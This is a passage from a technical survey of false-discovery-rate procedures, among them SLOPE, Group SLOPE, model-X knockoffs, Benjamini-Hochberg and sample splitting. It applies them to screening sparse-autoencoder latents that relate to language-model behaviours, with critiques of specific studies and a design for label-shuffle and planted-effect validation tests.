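When a table's columns do not look like independent normal variables, Bogdan and colleagues suggest estimating the leakage from the table itself. To set the penalty at rank $i$, the researcher randomly draws $i-1$ columns to stand in for the relevant features and one more for the null feature, then calculates the squared leakage from the formula above. The average over many draws replaces the leaked variance in the recursion. In a simulation with 5,000 genetic variants in 5,000 people, they used 5,000 draws per rank. The calculation took about 90 seconds and stopped at rank 31, where the sequence first began to rise. The variants were independent, and the result matched the Gaussian sequence up to that rank.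 For very large tables, estimating the penalties at a few dozen ranks and interpolating is enough.

This Monte Carlo correction controls the FDR approximately on average over all possible placements of the relevant features. For one fixed placement, Bogdan and colleagues expect it to work if the columns are exchangeable, meaning that no column has a special relationship with any other. Groups of related latents do not satisfy this. For example, suppose all 32,768 latents belong to groups of ten, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and none between groups. If 30 random latents stand in for the relevant features, fewer than 1% of draws will include one from the same group as the latent standing in for the null feature. The average leaked variance from this source is only about 0.1. But if a latent is actually relevant, each of the nine null latents in its group receives leakage of 3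 to 4 noise standard deviations. The correction is therefore roughly right for a typical null latent but far too small for those in the same group as a relevant one, which are the most likely to cause a false attribution.

### Estimating the noise level

All these penalties are multiples of the noise level $\sigma$, which researchers rarely know. With more prompts than features, they can fit an ordinary regression on every feature and use its residuals. Otherwise, Bogdan and colleagues propose an iterative method:

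1. Start with the standard deviation of the outcome as the estimate of $\sigma$.
2. Multiply the penalties by the estimate and fit SLOPE.
3. Fit an ordinary regression on the selected features. Divide its sum of squared residuals by $n$ minus the number of selected features minus 1, and take the square root as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stops changing.

The first noise estimate is too high because it includes the effects of the relevant features, so the first list of selected features is short and contains few false selections. As the estimate falls, the list usually grows. In the genetic simulations, the method converged quickly. Its final estimate was slightly too high because some effects remained undetected, and this kept the FDR a little below its target.

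The estimate can also be too low when there are few prompts. Null features usually get onto the list because they happen to match the noise, so the regression in step 3 removes too much of the noise from the residuals. Suppose leakage lets in ten null features that each have a score of 4.3. With 500 prompts, the estimate falls from 1 to about 0.80, and a penalty of 4.33 falls to about 3.5, which would admit several more null features out of 10,000. With 5,000 prompts, the estimate falls only to about 0.98. The noise estimate from repeated answers, described earlier, is a useful check.

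Feser and Evangelou list other estimators, including one that splits the data in two. They also ran a preliminary comparison of ways to tune SLOPE, including cross-validation and several noise estimates, and found none that controlled the FDR in every setting. They turn instead to Bayesian versions of SLOPE, which estimate the noise together with the coefficients and reduce the penalty on features that are probably relevant. The smaller penalty reduces shrinkage and therefore leakage. They report that these versions consistently controlled the FDR in simulations.

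### Pruning correlated features

Another approach is to remove correlated variables before fitting. Bogdan and colleagues began their analysis of HDL cholesterol with 1,878 genetic variants in 6,121 people. They dropped 486 variants that occurred only once. They then kept representatives from groups of correlated variants, starting with the strongest correlations and continuing until every pair had a correlation below 0.3. After they removed people with too much missing data, 777 variants and 5,375 people remained.

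SLOPE with the Gaussian correction and $q=0.05$ found 13 of the 14 variants that an earlier study of the same data described as affecting HDL. It selected nothing in regions without a known link to HDL. With the Monte Carlo penalties, which were only slightly higher at the ranks that mattered, SLOPE selected two fewer variants. To check the error rate, Bogdan and colleagues simulated outcomes on the pruned table, with up to 100 relevant variants placed at random. The FDR was close to the target for both penalty sequences. These results support using SLOPE on pruned tables, but they are little evidence of how it would have done with all the correlated variants left in.

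Pruning latents in the same way changes what a selection means. If latent 812 represents a group of six, selecting it is evidence that something in the group, or something correlated with it, is associated with the behaviour. The screen never compared latent 812 with the other five, so the selection does not support the claim that latent 812 itself is involved, even if the FDR guarantee holds exactly for the pruned table. A researcher should therefore record the members of each group, report the finding for the group, and include all six latents in any later intervention.

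The choice of representatives also matters. Bogdan and colleagues preferred the variants most strongly associated with HDL. This makes sense for finding the right variant in a region, but it uses the outcome to select variants before testing them. The strongest of ten null latents can be up to ten times as likely to exceed a given penalty as one chosen at random, though the increase is smaller when the ten are highly correlated. Choosing the latent that is active on the most prompts avoids this problem.

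Limiting pairwise correlation also does not prevent leakage from adding up across features. Pruning at a correlation of 0.3 would keep the null feature with four correlations of 0.25.

### Equal coefficients and groups

If correlated features stay in the table, SLOPE may select them together. As Kos and Bogdan put it, a decreasing penalty sequence shrinks coefficients both towards zero and towards each other. An earlier example showed that two identical latents get equal shares. For two features with correlation $r$ that hold the top two ranks and have positive coefficients, the fitted coefficients differ by

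$$\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2=\frac{(s_1-s_2)-(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}{1-r}$$

as long as the gap between their scores, $s_1-s_2$, exceeds the gap between the penalties. Otherwise they are equal. Without noise, the gap between the scores is $(1-r)(\beta_1-\beta_2)$, so the true coefficients have to differ by more than $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/(1-r)$ to get different estimates. The top two BH penalties for 10,000 features differ by 0.152. The true coefficients must therefore differ by more than 0.15 if the features are uncorrelated, by 1.5 if the correlation is 0.9, and by 15 if it is 0.99.

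Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.99, and one has a true coefficient of 15 while the other is null. SLOPE gives both a coefficient of about 5.3, while the lasso gives the first about 10.6 and leaves the second out. When there is noise, the lasso can also pick the wrong one. The corrected penalties are flatter, which weakens SLOPE's tendency to give correlated latents equal coefficients. With 500 prompts, the first two gaps between consecutive penalties are 0.07 and 0.02 and the rest are zero, so SLOPE treats most correlated latents much as the lasso does. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the corrected sequence to keep related latents together.

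Group SLOPE, developed by Brzyski and colleagues, selects groups that the researcher defines in advance. *Beyond False Discovery Rate* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Group SLOPE measures the size of each group's joint contribution to the prediction, $\lVert X_I\beta_I\rVert_2$, where $I$ lists the group's members, and applies ranked penalties to these group effects. A false discovery is now a selected group whose members together contribute nothing, and the group FDR is the expected share of these null groups among those selected. If 20 related latents form a group and one of them is relevant, selecting the group is correct.

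The theorem for Group SLOPE requires columns in different groups to be orthogonal, but allows any correlation within a group. With $m$ groups of equal size $l$, the penalty on the $i$th largest group effect is the $1-iq/m$ quantile of a chi distribution with $l$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of the length of a vector of $l$ independent standard normal variables. For 1,000 groups of five and $q=0.1$, the top penalty is about 5.07. Screening the 5,000 features separately would give a top penalty of 4.27, so grouping makes a feature harder to find when it is the only relevant member of its group. But five uncorrelated members with coefficients of 2.5 each have a joint effect of 5.6, which exceeds the group penalty, although none would be likely to pass alone. Group SLOPE would therefore suit a feature that an SAE has split among several latents.

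The groups have to come from the activations or from another dataset, without using the outcome. Clusters of latents that fire together, like the 814 in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, would be natural candidates. Clusters from real activations will still be somewhat correlated with each other, so the exact guarantee does not apply. Sparse-group SLOPE, a related method from Feser and Evangelou, penalizes groups and individual features at once, so it can drop some members of a selected group. It then has the usual difficulty of telling near-duplicates apart.

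### What large-sample theory allows

Most of the theory for non-orthogonal columns assumes that the columns are independent and normal, and lets the number of prompts $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow. The main results, introduced earlier, differ in the number $k$ of relevant features they allow.

| Source | Relevant features | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kos and Bogdan | $k/p$ and $k^2\log p/n$ shrink to zero | FDR goes to 0 and power to 1 if effects are strong |
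| Su and Candes | $k/p$ and $k\log p/n$ shrink to zero | Close to the best worst-case error in the coefficients, with nothing said about the FDR |
| *Sharp Trade-Offs in High-Dimensional Inference via 2-Level SLOPE* | A fixed share of the features, with $n/p$ also fixed | High power and a low FDP may be impossible together |

Kos and Bogdan call an effect strong if it exceeds $2\sqrt{2\log p}$ noise standard deviations, about twice the largest null score. With 32,768 features and 4,096 prompts, this threshold is a standardised coefficient of roughly 0.14. They need this condition for full power, but their simulations suggest that the FDR goes to zero even when it doesn't hold.

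The third result matters if a behaviour depends on thousands of latents. Both the lasso and SLOPE have a lowest possible FDP at each level of power, whatever the penalties. The lasso also has a separate limit on power, which can be even lower than the 57% mentioned earlier. If half the features are relevant and there are 0.3 prompts per feature, the lasso can find at most 36.69% of the relevant features. This is partly because it always has a solution with no more nonzero coefficients than prompts, which alone caps power at 60%.

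SLOPE can exceed that limit, but this does not make it a reliable screen in this setting, because even selecting every feature gives 100% power, with an FDP of 50% when half the features are null. Researchers know only upper and lower bounds on the best trade-off between power and FDP for general SLOPE, but they know it exactly for the two-level version, where it is close to the lower bound. Two-level SLOPE is also easier to tune because it has only two penalties and a split point, but choosing these to get the best trade-off requires knowing how common and how large the real effects are.

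### Controlling more than the average

The versions of SLOPE described so far aim to control only the FDR. *Stepdown SLOPE for Controlled Feature Selection* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the penalties to aim for two stricter goals.

Their k-SLOPE limits the probability of $k$ or more false selections to $\alpha$. (Here $k$ is a number the researcher chooses, unrelated to the number of relevant features.) With $m$ features, its penalties are

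$$\lambda_i=\begin{cases}\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\dfrac{k\alpha}{2m}\right), & i\le k,\\[2ex]\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\dfrac{k\alpha}{2(m+k-i)}\right), & i>k.\end{cases}$$

The k-SLOPE penalties are almost constant when selecting a short list from a large dictionary. With 32,768 latents, $k=5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, they stay at about 4.32 from rank 1 to rank 100, so k-SLOPE is practically a lasso with a relaxed Bonferroni penalty. Each null score exceeds that penalty with probability $k\alpha/m$, so on average at most $k\alpha$ null scores exceed it, and the chance that $k$ or more do is at most $\alpha$.

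F-SLOPE limits the probability that the FDP exceeds a chosen value $\gamma$, again to $\alpha$. A list of length $i$ can contain up to $\lfloor\gamma i\rfloor$ false selections without its FDP exceeding $\gamma$, so F-SLOPE sets the penalty at rank $i$ using the second line of the k-SLOPE formula with $k=\lfloor\gamma i\rfloor+1$. For 32,768 latents and $\gamma=\alpha=0.1$, the penalty at rank 100 is about 4.15, compared with 3.61 for standard SLOPE. This control also limits the FDR to $\gamma+(1-\gamma)\alpha$, here 19%. Controlling the FDR does not guarantee F-SLOPE's limit, because the FDR can be 10% even when the FDP exceeds 10% in nearly every analysis.

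Liang and colleagues show the difference in a simulation with 1,000 orthogonal columns, 50 of them relevant. Standard SLOPE had an FDR of 9.4%, but its FDP exceeded 10% in 45% of runs. For F-SLOPE, they report that this happened in 0.3% of runs, with full power. The 0.3% figure cannot come from the 100 runs they describe, but the difference is large enough that some imprecision would not change the conclusion. The effects were about 11 noise standard deviations, so strong that the stricter penalties barely reduced power. They would reduce it more if the effects were weak.

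Both theorems assume orthogonal columns and known, normal noise. The proofs also assume that the $k$th largest null score is independent of the other scores, which is generally false for a ranked score. The counting argument above is adequate for k-SLOPE when lists are short, but F-SLOPE's guarantee depends on this independence assumption. For independent normal columns, Liang and colleagues use Bogdan and colleagues' correction without a proof. In their simulations of this case, the FDP exceeded 10% in at most 7% of F-SLOPE's runs. With $k=2$, k-SLOPE made two or more false selections in up to 13% of runs. The target was 10%, and with 100 runs the excess could be chance.

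Zhang and colleagues extend both methods to groups as gk-SLOPE and gF-SLOPE. gk-SLOPE limits the probability of selecting $k$ or more null groups, and gF-SLOPE limits the probability that the share of selected groups that are null exceeds $\gamma$. The proofs require orthogonal groups. With normal columns and equal group sizes, this share exceeded 10% in up to 16% of runs for both extensions. That is again above the target of 10% of runs, but below Group SLOPE's 24% to 48%.

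Their power figures are harder to accept. With orthogonal columns, they report power of 98% to 100% for gF-SLOPE and 80% to 96% for Group SLOPE. But gF-SLOPE's penalties are higher at every rank, so it could never select more groups than Group SLOPE on the same data. The two sets of runs must have differed in some other way, so the reported gain in power is not a reason to choose gF-SLOPE. Its advantage is that it limits how often a list contains many false selections, which a researcher with a single dictionary and a single set of prompts may value more than a low average error rate.

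## Comparing SLOPE with other false discovery procedures

Researchers can use several procedures to limit false discoveries in an activation table. The simplest is to test each feature separately and apply BH to the results. If there are more prompts than features, they can also run an ordinary regression on all the features and apply BH to its p-values. This approach tests the same conditional null as SLOPE.

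Bogdan and colleagues ran these and other procedures in the HDL analysis from the previous section, where SLOPE found 13 of the 14 variants that an earlier study linked to HDL. BH on the full regression missed six, and the lasso with a Bonferroni penalty missed two. The cross-validated lasso selected 119 variants, including 90 that no other procedure selected. BH on one-variant tests selected a variant that SLOPE did not, in a region with no known link to HDL. The earlier study relied largely on one-variant tests, so its list is only a rough standard for judging the procedures.

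Bogdan and colleagues also compared SLOPE with BH on their simulated table of 5,000 independent variants, with a target FDR of 5%. With up to five relevant variants, the two did about equally well. With 50, SLOPE had a power of about 86% and BH 67%. They attribute this gap to the fact that a one-variant test treats the effects of the other 49 variants as noise, which raises the error variance from 1 to about 1.24.

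The power gap between SLOPE and BH is probably exaggerated. The printed formula for the test statistic divides the estimated coefficient by the error variance, when it should divide by the standard deviation. A rough calculation with the printed formula gives BH a power of about 68%, close to the reported figure, while the correct formula gives about 82%. On independent columns, SLOPE's real advantage over BH may be only a few percentage points.

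### When all the test results shift together

Bogdan and colleagues also simulate correlated test results. Five laboratories each run the same 1,000 experiments, and each laboratory has a bias that shifts all its results by the same amount. After averaging over the laboratories, each result has a variance of 1 and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The task is to find which of the 1,000 true means differ from zero. In the case they describe most fully, 50 of the means are 2.63, the rest are zero, and $q=0.1$.

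BH selected nothing in about 26% of runs. In the others, its FDP averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.28. The FDR over all runs was therefore about 0.12, not far above the target, but this average is a poor predictor of the FDP in any one list. The FDP was zero in about 65% of runs and ranged from 0 to 1 in the rest. The shared bias explains the variation, because a large bias pushes many null results past the thresholds at once.

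Before applying SLOPE to the same data, Bogdan and colleagues "whitened" the results by multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. This makes the errors independent and turns the problem into a regression with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ as the design matrix. The matrix has 1.4128 on its diagonal and −0.0014 everywhere else, so its columns are almost orthogonal. SLOPE kept the FDR at its target with up to 40 nonzero means and very close to it with up to 80. Its FDP also varied less than BH's, and its power was much higher.

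Most of the improvement probably comes from the whitening. In this example, whitening is almost the same as subtracting the average of all 1,000 results from each one, which removes the shared bias. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so a mean of 2.63 is now 3.7 standard deviations from zero. With nearly orthogonal columns, BH and SLOPE usually select almost the same features. BH on the whitened results should therefore do about as well as SLOPE, but the simulation did not include that comparison.

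Activation tables can have a similar problem. Suppose longer prompts raise the maximum activation of most latents, and the behaviour happens to be more common on the long prompts in one sample. Most of the one-latent tests will then shift together. Adjusting each test for prompt length would remove this shift, and the researcher could still use BH.

### How knockoffs work

BH and SLOPE both rely on theory to say how large a null feature's score is likely to be. Model-X knockoffs, the method that Candès and colleagues introduced in *Panning for Gold*, compare each feature with an artificial copy of itself instead. The procedure has four steps:

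1. Generate a copy, or knockoff, of every feature without looking at the outcome.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from all the features and all the copies. The lasso is a common choice.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's coefficient from the size of the original's, giving $W_j=|\hat\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the inequality below, and select every feature with $W_j\ge t$.

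$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

*DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) sets out two conditions that the copies must meet. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The copies must also carry no information about the outcome beyond what is in the original features. The second condition holds automatically if the researcher generates the copies from the features alone.

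If a feature is null, it is as likely as its copy to appear more important, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates the number of null features with $W_j \ge t$. If 40 features have a $W_j$ of at least 0.2 and three have a $W_j$ of −0.2 or less, the estimated FDP is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The proof of FDR control requires the extra 1, which makes the estimate slightly conservative.

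That extra 1 also sets a minimum length for any non-empty list. At $q=0.1$, the fraction cannot be 0.1 or less unless at least ten features pass. If a behaviour depends on only three latents, knockoffs will usually select nothing, however strong the effects are. BH and SLOPE can each select a single feature.

Knockoffs test the conditional null, and their guarantee does not depend on a linear model, normal errors or a known noise level. The guarantee therefore also holds for yes-or-no outcomes, although a model that fits the outcome badly will have less power. The researcher does need to know the joint distribution of the features. For language models, researchers can estimate it from much more text than the labelled prompts, because it is easy to record activations on unlabelled text.

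### Why near-duplicates reduce the power of knockoffs

A copy is useful only if the model can tell it apart from the original. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, use knockoffs to choose a network's inputs, not to screen its internal features, but the standard recipe they give applies to both. For standardised features, each copy has a correlation of $1-s$ with its original, where

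$$s=\min(2\lambda_{\min},\,1)$$

and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix.

If two latents have a correlation of 0.99, $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most 0.01 and $s$ is at most 0.02. Every copy then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The recipe uses the same $s$ for all features, so one pair of near-duplicates reduces the power to detect every latent in the table. The difference between a feature's score and its copy's score, relative to the noise, is proportional to $\sqrt s$, so the researcher needs about 50 times as many prompts for the same power when $s$ falls from 1 to 0.02. If two latents are identical, $s$ is zero, the copies are identical to the originals, and the procedure selects nothing.

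Knockoff constructions that choose a separate $s$ for each feature can largely limit the problem to the near-duplicates. Knockoffs still tend to miss both features in such a pair, whereas SLOPE tends to select both. A researcher can avoid this by pruning or grouping the latents first, but the finding then applies to a group of latents rather than to a single one.

### Using SLOPE coefficients in knockoffs

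The coefficients in step 2 can come from SLOPE, because swapping a feature with its copy changes only the sign of $W_j$. The comparison with the copies then controls the FDR, so the penalties don't have to. The researcher can therefore choose the penalties by cross-validation, which would ruin FDR control if SLOPE selected the features directly. *Identifying important predictors in large data bases* (2020) recommends a similar approach for the lasso. It uses a fairly small penalty, which ranks real features above null ones more reliably, and then cuts the list at the knockoff threshold.

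Feser and Evangelou tested SLOPE with knockoffs in simulations with 400 observations and usually 500 features, about 30 of them relevant. The features came in groups, usually with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The target FDR was 10%, and these are the averages over all their settings:

| Method | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE with the true noise level | 54% | 87% |
| SLOPE with cross-validation | 27% | 92% |
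| SLOPE with knockoffs | 10% | 79% |
| Lasso, then SLOPE on the features it selected | 8% | 88% |
| Bayesian SLOPE | below 1% | 94% |

The first row shows the risk of relying on SLOPE's own penalties. More than half of the selected features were false, even though the linear model was correct and the noise level was known. Kos and Bogdan's condition requires $k^2\log p/n$ to be close to zero, but here it was about 14.

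Knockoffs met the target on average, but with the lowest power of the five. In a preliminary study, however, they went well over the target when features were moderately or strongly correlated. Valid copies with the threshold above would have stayed within the target, so the likely cause is error in estimating the features' distribution. The Bayesian version did best, but it took 56 minutes on average, compared with 15 seconds for knockoffs, so it would be hard to use on tens of thousands of latents.

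SLOPE tends to give correlated features equal coefficients, which may be a disadvantage here. Suppose a relevant latent has a correlation of 0.98 with its copy and the two hold the top ranks. Without noise, the formula for equal coefficients implies that SLOPE ties their coefficients unless the latent's true coefficient is above about 7.5 noise standard deviations. A tie makes $W_j$ zero, so the latent can't be selected. The lasso does not force such ties.

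Knockoffs also have a problem when there are fewer prompts than features. *A Power Analysis for Model-X Knockoffs with ℓp-Regularized Statistics* (2020) compares knockoffs based on lasso coefficients with an ideal procedure that knows the best cut-off. The two methods had very similar power when there were at least as many observations as features, but knockoffs lost more power when there were fewer observations. A table with 32,768 latents and 4,096 prompts has only one prompt for every eight features.

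### The knockoff screen of sentiment latents

Enkhbayar used knockoffs for the film-review screen described at the beginning. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active latents, which left more sentences than features and made the covariance easier to estimate. Enkhbayar then generated knockoff copies from a normal distribution and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the 1,024 columns of latents and copies. At $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. Under the threshold rule, at most 11 latents could have had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or less.

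The FDR guarantee holds for copies drawn from the correct distribution, although Enkhbayar presents it as valid whatever the distribution of the features. SAE latents are far from normally distributed. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest $W_j$, was active on only 5.2% of sentences, so about 95% of its column is zeros. A copy drawn from a normal distribution, however, is almost never exactly zero and is sometimes negative.

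The mismatch can produce false selections because a normal copy reproduces correlations but not other kinds of dependence. Suppose latent A affects sentiment only above a certain level, and a null latent B fires only when A is above that level. The regression fits a straight line to A's effect, so B's column helps fit the jump that the line misses. B's copy helps less because it does not switch on at the same level. B's $W_j$ then tends to be positive, and knockoffs may select B although it adds no information about sentiment once A is known.

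Ge and Lu designed their method for data like this. They train a diffusion model, a kind of generative neural network, to produce the copies. They then replace each generated value with the value of the same rank in the real column, so a copy has the same number of zeros as its original. Their simulations used only 50 features.

Another problem is that the algorithm, as Ge and Lu print it, starts from random noise and does not use a row's original values, so the copies would be correlated with one another but not with the original features. The swap condition requires B's copy to have the same correlation with A as B does. Ge and Lu state that their copies meet this condition, but a researcher should check these correlations before using the copies.

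Enkhbayar's paper does not report the value of $s$, so readers cannot tell how distinct the copies were from the originals. The paper's recipe centres the columns but does not standardise them, so $s$ can be at most about twice the smallest variance among the 512 latents. Latents with much larger variances therefore get almost identical copies.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that 75% of the latents are noise conflicts with the paper's figures. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were negative or zero. If the copies were valid, null latents would be positive about as often as negative, so at most about 360 could be null. At least about 150 latents (30%) would then carry sentiment information that the other latents do not. With an FDR of 10%, we would expect about 116 of the 129 selected latents to be real discoveries, so dozens of the latents that the procedure did not select would also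 be relevant.

The paper also misreads the negative statistics. It describes the latents with the lowest values, down to −0.445, as misleading patterns whose copies provide more useful signal. But a negative statistic is not evidence that a latent is misleading. About half of all null latents should have one, and the method uses these negative values to estimate how many selections are false.

Enkhbayar also reports that the average $W_j$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected ones, and that the two groups differed by 1.79 pooled standard deviations. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because splitting any set of numbers into high and low values produces a gap. The same calculations on pure normal noise, comparing the top quarter with the rest, give a ratio of about 2.0 and a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations. The reported ratio is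 higher than noise would produce, but the reported difference is lower.

The paper also reports 77.4% classification accuracy on the training sentences, but it is inconsistent about whether the classifier used only the selected latents or all 512 latents and their copies. The difference matters because, even with random labels, an unpenalised linear classifier would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right with 1,024 columns and about 57% with 129. A penalty would lower both figures, but only accuracy on held-out sentences can show how well the classifier generalises.

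All the results come from one random seed, and because the knockoff copies are random, another seed would give a somewhat different list. Enkhbayar also did not test the procedure on labels with a known answer, so its actual error rate on these latents is unknown. Both checks would be easy to run because the code and data are public. The study shows that knockoffs can produce a long list from a few hundred latents, but not that 90% of the list is correct.

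### Splitting the prompts

Another option is to use the lasso on one half of the prompts to select a short list of latents, then test those latents on the other half with an ordinary regression and a Bonferroni correction for the length of the list. These tests remain valid even if the lasso selected many null latents, because the second half wasn't used to select them. The method doesn't require orthogonal columns, artificial copies or a known noise level.

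Sample splitting can have power close to SLOPE's. With 4,096 prompts and a list of 100 latents, the cut-off at the 5% level is about 3.48 standard errors, so a latent needs a standardised coefficient of about 0.077 to have a 50% chance of passing. SLOPE's largest penalty for 32,768 latents corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.073. However, the lasso must first select the latent for the list, and a different random split can give a different result.

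The main weakness is again the missing-feature problem, because the second regression includes only the latents on the list. If the lasso selects B and leaves out A, B can pass. Selecting more latents in the first step reduces this risk.

The fourth method in Feser and Evangelou's table also starts with the lasso, but it then runs SLOPE on the same data, so it lacks the protection of a held-out test. Its FDR was below the target on average but exceeded it with more than 750 features.

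Older criteria that lower the penalty per feature as the list of selected features grows are another option. *Identifying important predictors in large data bases* tests two such criteria, mAIC2 and mBIC2, on 256 features arranged in correlated blocks, 28 of them relevant. With no correlation, the FDR was 7% for mAIC2 and 10% for mBIC2, and both rates rose only slowly as the correlation within blocks increased to 0.6. A stepwise search makes these criteria practical for large tables, but it may not find the best list.

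### Has anyone tried SLOPE on model features?

No published study appears to have used SLOPE yet to screen a language model's neurons, directions or latents. *Pattern recovery by SLOPE* (2022) says that integrating SLOPE with deep neural networks would soon be possible, but this seems to mean penalising a network's weights during training, which is a different task from identifying which of its features are involved in a behaviour. Enkhbayar's study, the closest example here, used the lasso.

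The choice therefore depends on which null hypothesis matters and which method's assumptions the table comes closest to meeting. BH is enough for finding latents worth a closer look. SLOPE suits a table with many prompts, few relevant features and weak correlations. Group SLOPE is better when related latents form clear groups, and knockoffs are better when the outcome is far from linear and the researcher can model the activations well. Running BH alongside SLOPE is also useful, because a latent that only BH selects may be like B, associated with the behaviour only through another latent.

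| Procedure | Null hypothesis tested | What it assumes | What it selects | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH on one-latent tests | The latent has no association with the behaviour | Valid p-values that are independent or have a suitable form of positive dependence | Single latents, including those related to the behaviour only through others | One chance pattern can bring in a whole block of correlated latents |
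| SLOPE | The latent's coefficient is zero in the full regression | A linear model, orthogonal columns, and normal errors with a known noise level | Single latents, often with equal coefficients for correlated ones | Shrinkage of real effects leaks into correlated null latents |
| Group SLOPE | The group's members together contribute nothing | The same as SLOPE, but only columns in different groups must be orthogonal | Whole groups | It does not show which member matters, and correlated groups weaken the guarantee |
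| Model-X knockoffs | The latent adds no information to the other latents | A known joint distribution of the latents, but no particular model of the outcome | Single latents, with at least ten on any nonempty list at $q=0.1$ | Inaccurate copies can raise the FDR, and near-duplicates reduce power |

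## Testing the screen on data where the answer is known

Real activation tables violate some assumption of every procedure compared above, so a researcher has to measure how often a screen goes wrong, using data in which the null features are known. The researcher can shuffle the labels, which makes every feature null, or simulate the outcome from a few chosen latents, which makes all the other latents null. Another option is to replace the model with a randomly initialised one, which removes everything the model learned in training.

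### Shuffling the labels

The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the prompts, leaves the activation table unchanged and reruns the screen. This breaks every association between the features and the outcome, so any feature the screen selects is a false discovery. Because every feature is null, the FDR equals the FWER, and both equal the long-run share of shuffles that give a non-empty list. At $q=0.1$, about 50 of 500 shuffles may give one. The standard error of that share is 1.3 percentage points, or about seven shuffles, so 60 non-empty lists would be no cause for concern but 80 would.

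This check takes little compute for SLOPE, which selects nothing exactly when, for every $k$, the $k$ largest scores add up to no more than the $k$ largest penalties. This rule also holds for correlated columns, so each shuffle requires only the scores, not a full fit.

Each shuffled run has to repeat every step that used the outcome, including preselection, the noise estimate and any tuning. Suppose a researcher keeps the 512 latents most correlated with sentiment out of 32,768, then applies BH to those 512 at $q=0.1$. If all the latents are null and independent, the largest of the 512 p-values will be about 0.016. BH's threshold at rank 512 is 0.1, so BH selects all 512. If the researcher repeats the preselection in every shuffle, BH will select all 512 nearly every time, which exposes the mistake. If the researcher instead preselects once with the real labels and shuffles afterwards, BH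 will select any latents in only about 10% of shuffles, and the mistake will go unnoticed.

Shuffling also reveals the problem with rare latents and rare behaviours. In the earlier example of 10,000 rare latents, the screen would select hundreds of them in nearly every shuffle.

The shuffle has to preserve any dependence between rows. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) collected 100 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes. In each of 200 shuffles, they randomly divided the answers into groups of the original sizes and recorded the largest difference in mean activation over all the latents. Comparing a real difference with these 200 maxima corrects for the number of latents, even if the latents are correlated. But shuffling single answers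 treats the 100 answers to a prompt as independent. If a latent's activations had a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the true standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 times the one estimated from the shuffles. Shuffling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together, would avoid this. There are about 138 billion ways to divide 40 prompts into two groups of 20, so there would still be enough distinct shuffles.

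In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, every concept tested passed a shuffle test easily, because the concepts vary smoothly from one grid point to the next and shuffling destroys that smoothness.

Shuffling one latent's column instead of the labels is not a valid test of that latent's conditional null, because it also breaks the latent's correlations with the other latents. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) makes this point about a similar test of whether a network's routing weights add information to its outputs.

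A screen can pass the label shuffle and still have a high FDR on the real labels. Shuffling removes the real effects, so SLOPE has none to shrink and no signal leaks into the null features. For example, the null feature discussed earlier has a correlation of 0.25 with each of four strong features. SLOPE selects it about 58% of the time when those four effects are present, but it has about a 1-in-100,000 chance of exceeding the top penalty when the labels are shuffled.

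### Planting effects in the real table

To measure errors when real effects are present, the researcher can keep the activation table, choose some latents and simulate an outcome from only those. Every other latent is then a conditional null, so the researcher can count the false selections.

Bogdan and colleagues tested SLOPE on simulated data built from their pruned genetic table of 777 variants. They picked 0 to 100 of its columns at random, gave each an effect of $\sqrt{2\log p}\approx 3.65$ against a noise level of 1, and averaged the FDP over 500 repetitions. They estimated the noise level in each run, as they had for the real data, so the simulation included errors from that step.

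Random placement is not enough for latents. Suppose 10% of placements fall in crowded parts of the dictionary and have an average FDP of 50%, while the others have an average of 5%. The overall FDR is 9.5%, which meets a 10% target, but a behaviour that really depends on a crowded part would produce a list that is half false. The researcher therefore needs to vary the placement deliberately. For a table of 4,096 prompts and 32,768 latents, with every column scaled to length 1, the design could look like this:

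| What varies | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of planted latents | 10, 30 and 100 | The corrected penalties stop falling at about rank 33 |
| Size of each effect | 4.6 and 9.1 noise standard deviations | These are $\sqrt{2\log p}$ and twice that, the level Kos and Bogdan call strong |
| Placement | Random | Matches the genetic simulation |
| | Latents with no correlation above 0.2 | Shows the error rate without close neighbours |
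| | Latents with a null neighbour correlated above 0.5 | Tests leakage into a single neighbour |
| | Several latents that share a moderately correlated null neighbour | Tests leakage that adds up |

This gives 24 combinations. For each one, the researcher would:

1. Choose the latents and the signs of their effects with a recorded random seed.
2. Simulate the outcome as $y=X\beta+z$. The errors $z$ can be normal, or they can be the real screen's prediction errors, shuffled across prompts. For a yes-or-no behaviour, draw each answer from a logistic model with the same overall frequency as the real behaviour.
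3. Run the whole screen, including preselection and noise estimation.
4. Record the FDP, the power, whether the list is empty, and each false selection's highest correlation with a planted latent.
5. Repeat 500 times.

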